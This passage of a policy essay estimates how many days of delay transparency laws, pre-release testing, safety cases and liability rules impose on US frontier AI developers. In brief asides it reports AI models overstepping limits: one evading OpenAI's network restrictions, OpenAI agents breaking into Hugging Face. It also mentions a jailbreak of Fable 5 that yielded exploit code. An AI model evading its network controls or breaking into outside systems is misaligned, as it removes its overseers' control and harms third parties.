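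For an alternative estimate, Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed in the first year. ChatGPT answered 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. This is weak evidence, because nobody has checked such answers against a company's actual records, and ChatGPT's was below the official figure. Rinehart calls all the estimates in his article "heroic." The official average also depends on how many companies have to report, and it is calculated using the maximum number. If only five had to report, the same 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 each, close to Claude's answer.

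Rinehart's article also gives much larger cost estimates for California's privacy rules. After talking to people in the industry, official economists estimated that a risk assessment under those rules would take each business 120 hours in the first year. Rinehart prefers to assume that all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law must comply, which gives a cost of $8–12 billion over ten years. A further rule on automated decisions would cost $31–49 billion. These totals may matter for AI adoption across the economy, but they don't measure delay at the frontier, because almost none of the businesses train frontier models.

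Claude's 1,140 hours can serve as a high estimate for one frontier developer. Suppose the developer has 500 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and that all the compliance work takes time away from research. It would then lose 0.11% of its research hours. If progress slows in proportion, the delay is about ten hours a year. With Alexander's tenfold allowance for complexity and delay, it would be about four days a year, and the US would need some 50 years to lose a seven-month lead.

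The delay estimated from dollar costs is even smaller. Rinehart quotes the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who thought the Commerce Department's rule could cost a company up to $815,500 a year. That is 0.011% of Anthropic's 2025 bill for compute and infrastructure. This cost would delay each model by about 36 minutes under the lost-compute formula, assuming fivefold growth.

Paperwork would delay a release most if a company left the whole year's worth until a model was ready and assigned it to ten people the launch couldn't proceed without. Each would have 114 hours of work, which would delay the release by nearly three weeks, although the rest of the laboratory could carry on with the next model.

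State compliance may take more hours than the federal rule would have, since the company has to write a framework, run a whistleblower channel and, in Illinois, work with an auditor. But California's legislature found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, so part of the work predates the law, and much of the work can serve several states at once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice, which weakens the separate objection that developers face many differing state laws.

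The audit's cost is harder to estimate, but the cost that would delay each of a company's models by one day is easy to calculate. At fivefold annual growth, it is 0.44% of the company's compute, or about $32 million for Anthropic in 2025. An annual check of documents and internal controls seems unlikely to cost that much. Alexander's figure of 1–2% of training costs is well above this level, but it also covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

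### The first year under SB 53

Outsiders can see little of how SB 53 works in practice. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports, but neither has to report how long compliance took. A lawsuit would publicly reveal a breach of the law, but not how much time other developers spent complying with it.

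A delay or restricted release made for safety reasons counts as a slowdown caused by SB 53 only if the developer would have released the model sooner or more widely without the law. This applies to the delays described earlier, which Anthropic attributes to safety and security concerns, and to Claude Mythos, which it released to a restricted group in April 2026. SB 53 requires a report on such a model but does not require the developer to restrict it.

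Developers' political choices are somewhat better evidence of the burden. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, which repeats the duties in California's SB 53 and adds an audit. By the time the Illinois bill passed, they had had several months' experience of SB 53. Companies may support a rule to win goodwill or influence a future federal law, but they would be unlikely to back this one if SB 53 had seriously delayed their models. Industry has been less friendly to outside checks elsewhere. CSIS describes fierce opposition to a third-party requirement in New York's original bill. Legislators then removed it, and California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53.

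SB 53 did not stop frontier releases after January 2026. By mid-June, Anthropic had released two powerful models, Mythos and Fable. But there have been too few launches for a comparison of progress before and after January to show whether the law delayed each one by a week.

Epoch's Capabilities Index is a better measure of progress than a count of releases, but it is too coarse to detect a delay of ten hours or four days. Epoch counts scores within one point of each other as equal, and if the best American score rises by 15 points a year, one point corresponds to 24 days. The best score also changes only when a better model comes out, so postponing a single launch from late December to early January would make progress look slower in 2025 and faster in 2026.

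Even a large change in the index would have several possible causes. Developers had more compute in 2026 than in 2025, and their models did more of the research. The federal government also became involved after Mythos. CSIS lists new agreements for CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, a voluntary federal testing framework in June, and an export-control directive the same month that blocked foreigners from using Mythos and Fable. Companies also knew about SB 53 from September 2025 and could prepare, so part of any slowdown may have come before the law took effect.

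SB 53 covers the leading American developers together, which leaves no good comparison group. Smaller companies differ from them in too many ways, and a US delay could slow Chinese developers too. Faster progress in 2026 would not prove that the law did no harm, because progress might have been even faster without it.

### Trade secrets, audits and legal caution

Mandatory disclosure could shorten the American lead without slowing any American developer, if Chinese companies learned something useful from it. But the published documents contain little that would help them. The laws require developers to disclose risk assessments, safety procedures and facts about a model's use, but not training data, algorithms or model weights. Developers may also redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to explain the redactions as far as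 those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

The confidential reports are more sensitive because they can concern models that nobody outside the company has seen. A hacker who broke into a state office might learn what an unreleased model can do, and knowing that something is possible helps a competitor. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff who need the information, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The office receives summaries, though, so someone who wants to copy a frontier model would gain much more by stealing it from the developer, which the framework's security provisions are meant to make harder.

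The fear that audits will turn into approvals has a better basis. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that New York's financial regulator can write new rules under the act, including extra reporting duties. Illinois added a mandatory audit less than a year after California decided against one. A cautious company might also ask its auditor to review each model before release, even though the law requires only an annual check. If each review took four weeks and no other work went on at the same time, it would delay every release by four weeks.

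The Illinois auditor currently can't stop a release or a training run. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) stresses that the audits test whether companies have complied with their own standards. An approval regime would need a new law giving someone the power to refuse, and state legislation has not moved steadily in that direction. Governor Hochul objected that New York's first bill wasn't specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amended version moved closer to California's. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The White House turned to reviewing models because of Mythos, before any state audit had happened. A dangerous new capability may well be more likely to lead to an approval regime than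 the gradual expansion of an audit.

The objection closest to Krishnan's worry about friction is that transparency mandates make companies legally cautious. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so lawyers will want to read what its safety researchers publish. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues warn in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that a published framework may also expose a company to other California laws, including its false advertising law. Researchers may become reluctant to put doubts about a model in writing. Managers may build extra time into every deadline, or make the framework so vague that the company can hardly violate it.

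The laws limit this exposure by exempting statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits under their Acts. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation. California's largest fine equals what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 72 minutes in 2025, so a large company has more reason to fear the publicity than the fine.

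The two-week assessment before internal deployment could delay progress by up to four weeks a year, like the recurring two-week wait in the previous section. That is several times the high estimate for compliance hours. A company that decided the wait was too long could change its framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It might be reluctant to do so publicly, in which case the law would be responsible for some of the delay, but the law adds nothing to the wait if the company would have done the assessment anyway.

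## Pre-deployment testing and approval before release

Unlike transparency laws, testing rules can take away developers' power to decide when a model is ready for release. How much this slows them depends on what has to wait for the test.

In the lightest design, outside evaluators test successive versions of a model while the developer goes on training it, so nothing has to wait. OpenAI has made such arrangements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and researchers from Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. The evaluators can see unfinished models and source code and can question the engineers,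 so they slow the developer mainly by taking up engineers' time. If five of a laboratory's 500 researchers worked full-time helping evaluators, and progress slowed in proportion, the laboratory would lose 1% of its speed, or just under four days a year.

Under a fixed notice period, the developer must give the government a model a set number of days before releasing it, but may then release it whatever the government has found. This is the mildest kind of release gate, because the developer knows the date in advance and can prepare the launch in the meantime. Under a stricter gate, the developer cannot release the model until someone approves it, which could take any length of time unless the law sets a deadline.

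A gate can also come earlier, before a training run or before the company's own staff may use a new model. Developers can keep working on the next model while they wait to release the current one, as in the earlier example of a three-month gate, but a wait before training or internal deployment delays development directly.

### Indirect costs of a release gate

A release gate can still slow the laboratory through lost revenue, lost feedback from users, and staff who have to work with the testers.

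If a gate holds a model for 30 days, and the model would have raised the developer's revenue by 20%, the hold costs the developer 1.6% of a year's revenue. If spending on compute falls by the same share, the lost-compute formula gives a delay of about four days at fivefold growth. For a model that would have raised revenue by 50%, the delay is nine or ten days. Both delays are probably overestimates in the short run, because developers book chips years ahead and pay for many of them with investors' money. During the hold, the developer can also do research on some of the chips meant for the new model's customers. A gate that applied to only one developer would cost it more, since customers could switch to a rival, though that rival would often be American too.

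The effect of delaying user feedback is harder to quantify, and nobody seems to have measured it. Customers find faults that testers miss. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which announced a limited trial of the model, says the company will use customers' reactions to reduce unnecessary refusals. A hold postpones these lessons, but it delays the next model only if training has to wait for them. That seems unlikely for most of the work, because developers already have plenty of data from earlier models and plenty of tasks that a computer can check.

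If 20 of the 500 researchers spent the 30 days on the government's tests, the laboratory would lose 1.2 days of work. It would lose more if those 20 were the people the next model most needed. Counting both lost revenue and staff time, the 30-day hold delays progress inside the laboratory by about five days. If three models were held this way every year, the lost revenue would keep the developer 11 or 12 days behind, and the staff time would set it back another three or four days each year.

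### How long tests have taken

So far, testers have mostly worked within whatever time developers allowed. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that month that some testers of OpenAI's models were now given only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. The shorter tests may well have been worse, but they show that a developer in a hurry can have a model tested without waiting long.

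CAISI's voluntary tests of unreleased models focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). CAISI had run 40 such evaluations by May 2026, according to the news digest SenX AI (2026). Public accounts rarely include how long the tests took, so we can't tell from them how much, if at all, each test delayed a launch.

The computing cost of testing is small. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips for automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to about $1.4 million. Cutting Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure by that amount would delay a model by about an hour, assuming compute grows fivefold a year.

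### The June 2026 executive order

The main federal policy on testing is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gives federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the framework covers. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."

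The 30-day maximum was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

Under the order's text, the 30-day period also ends when trusted partners get the model, not at public release as many readers assumed. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, for example, describes a review 30 days before public release. The public may have to wait longer. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did. If the developer needed three weeks of that time to prepare the launch anyway, the release would be delayed by 23 days.

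The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials therefore can't use that section to require approval, but the order doesn't stop them from using other laws to do so, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Anthropic describes what followed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of this, the government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check customers'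 nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but blocked harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, as Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* notes.

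The government therefore required part of this delay by law, and the rest occurred because complying selectively was difficult. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it partly restricted internal deployment. If a third of the company's researchers were foreign nationals, and Fable 5 made them 20% more productive than the next-best model did, losing it for 18 days would set the laboratory back by one day of work. If every researcher lost it, the setback would be three days. Under the earlier assumptions, the lost revenue adds a little over two days, for a total of three to five days.

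The suspension came after release, so it is weak evidence of how long a test before release would take, but it shows how a disagreement over standards can cause delay. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. The company considered the problem minor, while the government thought it serious enough for export controls. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. If Anthropic and the government had already agreed on such a scale, they might have settled the matter in days.

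### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had its own model ready while Fable 5 was still off the market. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Everyone else got them on 9 July, 13 days later.

OpenAI says it limited the release at the government's request and doesn't want this to become normal procedure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*, citing Politico, adds that the company had not originally planned to limit it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration approved the wider launch. A White House official denied this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing themselves.

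These accounts are compatible. OpenAI agreed to a government request that it had no legal obligation to accept. But the request came soon after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had reason to doubt that it could safely refuse.

During the 13 days, partners used the models, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI kept testing its safeguards. Axios' source said OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The announcement mentions no limit on how OpenAI's own researchers could use the models. If ten of 500 researchers were occupied and the lost revenue follows the earlier assumptions, OpenAI lost about two days. The true figure is probably lower, because some paying customers had access from the start.

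### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing

Anthropic would go further than the executive order. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the company's proposal, Amodei argues that transparency laws suited a time when the risks were uncertain, and that governments should now treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Independent experts would have to test the models, and the government could block or reverse the release of a dangerous one.

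The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to their best models would review it.

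The framework recommends some power to block or deter dangerous models and offers several versions. In the main one, an agency could act if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, hired an unqualified or biased evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further covered models until it had fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

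The framework sets no fixed waiting period before release, although Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests required approval before release. The evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report, and a developer in good standing could release a model between two reviews. For such a developer, the proposal would slow development about as much as testing alongside development does. A developer in breach might have to wait months to release its next model while its competitors carried on.

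Lawmakers could easily make this slower, for instance by requiring an independent test of every model before release. Six weeks of testing with no overlap would delay each release by 42 days and the laboratory by about seven days. The requirement to give evaluators enough time might also lengthen tests, because nobody has defined "enough" and a careful evaluator will usually want more time.

The framework would allow an agency to prohibit "deployment of further covered models," but elsewhere it uses "deployment" for both internal and external use. If the prohibition covered use by a developer's own researchers, it would slow progress inside the laboratory. Any law based on this proposal should therefore specify whether the prohibition includes internal use.

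### Safety cases before training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries use safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI and calls them an "aspirational north star."

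卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The document covers how the developer trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model, and how it monitors the run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team replies. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was already introducing these steps in its own laboratory.

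Suppose the dissenting report takes a week, the reply half a week and the leaders' decision another half. The run has to wait for these two weeks. If a new model comes every 24 weeks, this is the recurring wait calculated earlier, which sets progress back by somewhere between two weeks in total and four weeks every year. The team could shorten the wait by writing most of the case, and having it criticised, during the previous run. If only the final decision remained and it took two days, the loss would be at most about four days a year. A refusal, or a new fault that invalidates the case, can also delay the run. After a model got round OpenAI's network restrictions in September, there was a halt of 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

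The safeguards slow progress more than the paperwork does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run models rather than update them). If monitored work and its monitoring together take half of a laboratory's compute, monitoring uses about 8% of the total. This causes a one-off delay of about 20 days at fivefold growth a year, or 29 days at threefold. OpenAI also reports that the stricter security requirements have caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, but it doesn't give a number of days.

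OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow the company's releases. A law requiring the same reviews would add very little delay for OpenAI, but more for competitors that review their models less.

On 30 November, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before building more powerful systems, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The first limit would depend on whether a developer could reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare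 between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Until that is settled, nobody can sensibly estimate the delay. It would be zero for a developer that already had good monitoring and indefinite for one that couldn't get it to work.

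The table lists the estimates so far. They assume fivefold compute growth and a laboratory of 500 researchers. The estimates for holds on release also assume a model that raises revenue by 20%.

| Measure | Further assumptions | Delay to release | Delay inside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alongside development | 5 researchers help full-time | None directly | 4 days a year |
| Executive order | 30 days, no overlap, 20 researchers tied up | 30 days | 5 days |
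| Fable 5 suspension | Some or all researchers lose the model | 19 days off sale | 3–5 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | 10 researchers tied up | 13 days | 2 days |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer complies | None directly | 4 days a year |
| Anthropic's framework plus a test of each model | 6 weeks, no overlap, 20 researchers tied up | 42 days | 7 days |
| Safety case before each run | 2-week review every 24 weeks | Same as inside | 2 weeks once to 4 weeks a year |
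| Monitoring of training | Half of compute affected | Same as inside | 20 days once |

The 20% rise in revenue is the weakest assumption, and readers who prefer another figure can scale that part of the delay up or down. Even so, the release gates would have to hold models for many months to delay the laboratory by one month. The reviews before training could cause a one-month delay in just over a year if they never overlapped with other work.

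### Why planes and drugs take years to approve

One objection to Amodei's comparison with aviation is that approving an aircraft takes much longer than the time between AI models. The Federal Aviation Administration says that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. Amodei puts the typical time for a drug candidate to get through the American or European system at seven to eight years. If a new AI model comes out every 24 weeks, a model that spent seven years in approval would be 15 generations old when it was released.

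However, developers spend most of that time building and testing the product rather than waiting for a regulator to decide. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX 8 in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, but it was still designing and building the plane for most of that period and didn't fly it until 2016. Drug trials take years because companies have to recruit patients, treat them and observe the results, and they usually test a drug on a few people before giving it to thousands. Once the evidence is complete and the Food and Drug Administration has accepted the application, the agency aims to decide within about ten months, or six for urgent drugs. It took three weeks to authorise Pfizer's Covid vaccine in 2020, after the company had run stages of its trials in parallel and the agency had followed the work closely.

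Model tests have few of these delays. An evaluator can run thousands of copies of a model at once, restart within hours if something goes wrong, and doesn't have to wait for metal to fatigue or patients to relapse. Some tests do take longer. To find out whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work, an evaluator has to recruit beginners and watch them work for weeks, but could do much of this with an earlier version of the model.

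Other causes of delay do apply to AI. AI evaluators haven't agreed on what makes a model safe, as the argument over Fable 5 showed, whereas aviation regulators have had decades to decide what a safe aircraft is. Testing can also restart when a developer changes a model, whether to fix it after a failed test or to make a new version, which may happen several times a year. Officials also tend to get more blame for approving something that kills people than for delaying something useful, which gives them a reason to ask for another test.

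A shortage of evaluators could be worse than any of these. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet. If an agency could test only one model at a time and each test took six weeks, ten submissions a year would create 60 weeks of work, and the backlog would grow by eight weeks a year. After three years, a new model would wait nearly six months for its test to begin, even though each test still took six weeks.

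A law can prevent this by letting the release go ahead if the agency has not decided by a deadline. US drug regulation has such a rule at an earlier stage, where a company may begin human trials 30 days after it applies unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. An overworked agency might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time, so a deadline works best if the agency also has enough staff. A long queue would slow frontier development much more if the same agency also had to approve training runs.

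### China's approval before release

Since 15 August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public in mainland China a service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and its provincial offices test the models themselves. The rules don't apply to research or to systems that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without registering.

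The tests mainly concern content, so a model could pass them and still be dangerously good at hacking. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are expected to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and commercial misconduct. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list.

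Registering the algorithm should take no more than 30 working days once the file is complete. The security assessment takes longer. In 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first assessment for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot chatbot to invited testers in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the public until 31 August, 24 weeks later, although the rules were still a draft for most of that time.

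There is little sign that this slowed Chinese developers' research. Baidu announced an improved model, Ernie 3.5, in June 2023, while the public was still waiting for the chatbot, and followed it with Ernie 4.0 in October. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, so by then the approval requirement was not keeping many products off the market. DeepSeek produced a competitor to o1 within four months under the same rules. But nobody can observe how fast these companies would have moved without the rules, and filtering training data and answers for political content must take some of their engineers' time.

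Like an American release gate, registration could distort comparisons of released models, here by making Chinese laboratories look further behind than they are. The effect is probably small, because Chinese companies tend to release models quickly and foreign testers can often download a model's weights instead of using a service registered in China.

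## Liability rules

Any delay from liability rules comes from how developers react to the prospect of paying for harm, because the rules do not require them to complete any step before training or releasing a model. A developer may set money aside for claims, buy insurance, ask lawyers to review more decisions, or keep a risky product off the market.

### Kinds of liability rule

Under negligence, the ordinary American rule for accidents, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A developer can avoid liability by being as careful as a court would expect, but courts have hardly begun to define that standard for frontier models. Companies may therefore run more or fewer tests than the law turns out to require, depending on how cautious they are.

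Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. In product liability, which lawyers usually describe as strict, the victim still has to prove that the product was defective. Many American courts also ask whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful. A purer form of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where the victim doesn't have to prove a defect or a lack of care. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes putting advanced AI in this category. A developer would then have a reason to withhold a model whose risks no reasonable precaution could remove.

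A damage cap limits what victims can recover, either in total or for one kind of loss, such as pain and suffering. It matters most to a developer that fears a ruinous judgment. A safe harbour protects developers that have met stated conditions. The RISE Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if the developers published technical details about those systems. If a safe harbour required a certificate for each model, most developers would probably wait for it before releasing the model, even though no law required them to wait.

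Compulsory insurance replaces a rare, large loss with regular premiums. It also lets insurers demand tests before they offer cover. If no insurer will cover a model, the developer can't legally release it. This could happen. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. The nuclear industry avoids this problem by combining insurance with a cap on liability. American reactor operators buy private cover and share the cost of a large accident up to a total of about $16 billion.

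### Expected payouts and the compute budget

For a single type of harm, the expected payout in a year is the chance that the developer will have to pay multiplied by the damages. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute. This is more than Anthropic's bill for 2025 but less than half its rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose also that every dollar of expected payout means a dollar less for compute. The lost-compute formula, at fivefold growth, then gives these delays:

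| Harm | Chance of having to pay in a year | Damages | Expected payout | One-off delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary lawsuits | Certain | $1 million each | $100 million | 2 days |
| Serious cyberattack | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | 5 hours |
| Serious cyberattack | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | 2 days |
| Catastrophe | 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion | 24 days |

The case count in the first row is high for one developer. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against all AI developers in the US, about as many as the table lists for one. Insurance would make little difference to the delay. If an insurer charged 50% more than the expected payout to cover the 1% risk of a cyberattack, the premium would be $15 million and the delay about eight hours.

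A company's expected payouts understate the expected damage when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the owners can't lose more than the company, so their expected loss is $5 billion a year. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it does, and liability gives such a company too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

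Even so, the risk of bankruptcy can matter far more to the owners than ordinary lawsuits. Suppose a finished model would earn $10 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and more work on its safeguards would cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, this work saves the owners an expected $5 million. The model would earn that in just over four hours, so liability would give them no reason to delay the release by even a day. If the disaster would destroy the $500 billion company, the same work saves them an expected $2.5 billion, or three months of the model's earnings, and they should be willing to delay the release by up to that long.

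If a new model raises revenue by 20%, as assumed earlier, a three-month wait before release would delay progress inside the laboratory by only 11 or 12 days. Bankruptcy would be worse for the company, but the country would still have the company's chips and researchers, and other American laboratories would be keen to get them.

Liability could slow research more directly if developers had to worry about what their models do before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. If developers had to pay large sums for accidents like this, their lawyers might want to review training runs as well as products. With a new model every 24 weeks, a one-week review before each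 run would delay progress by at least one week in total and at most about two weeks every year. A strict rule for dangerous activities would make these reviews more likely, because it could apply to training and testing as well as to products.

### Evidence from other industries

Few studies have tested the common claim that American product liability stifles innovation, and most of those concern medicine. One exception, Viscusi and Moore (1993), compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Average liability costs were associated with 15% higher research spending relative to sales, but very high costs were associated with lower spending. A firm that expects claims has a reason to design safer products, but a firm that expects too many may give up developing them. Because the study compares different firms at one time, the link between liability costs and research may arise because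 inventive firms make riskier products and therefore pay more for insurance.

Changes in the law provide a better test. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) compares American states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 1985 and 2005 with states that didn't. After a state introduced a cap, its inventors applied for about 14% fewer patents on medical instruments. The fall was larger in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery, and patents on non-medical instruments didn't fall. The likely reason is that caps made doctors less afraid of lawsuits, so they bought fewer devices that make treatment safer. Most of the effect appeared only after five years, which is a long time in AI.

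Actual lawsuits had a different effect from the threat of them. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a firm was about 40% less likely to apply for regulatory approval of a new device in the category under litigation. Its applications in other categories and its patenting didn't slow, and its new devices were safer. Applications in the affected category recovered soon after the lawsuit ended.

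For AI, this suggests that lawsuits would delay some releases without slowing research much. They could also delay safety fixes, because lawyers advise firms to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. A plaintiff's lawyer may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. A few weeks of legal argument over each change to an AI model is plausible, though a seven-year freeze on anything important would be absurd, since developers change their models all the time.

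The clearest example of liability harming innovation is a case in which patients sued a supplier. DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, which went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had more money. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but spent more than $40 million over ten years. It had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the polymer in the implants.

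DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, even with the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits excluded from the study. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily get materials elsewhere. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers didn't fall, because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover four or five years later.

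Liability can also drive makers out of a market. In the 1980s, parents sued the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it had injured their children. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011), in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, recounts that lawsuits rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and that two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a figure of $1.3 billion for the claims made in 1984, more than 20 times that year's sales. Plaintiffs rarely get all they claim, but insurers had become reluctant to cover the makers.

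Congress responded in 1986 with a manufacturer-funded compensation scheme that handles most claims outside the ordinary courts. According to the Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication, the manufacturer Connaught later said it had cut the vaccine's price by 59% since 1987, mainly because it expected fewer lawsuits.

A frontier developer is in a much stronger position than a vaccine maker was. Claims worth 20 times the compute budget alone would total $200 billion for the developer in the example. Such a developer is more likely to do what DuPont did and abandon a small, risky use while keeping the rest of its business. It might stop its models from giving medical advice or refuse to sell to companies that make medical devices. FIRE expects developers who face broad liability to restrict useful answers in this way. That would slow adoption and hurt start-ups that depend on the model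 most, but the developer could keep training better models.

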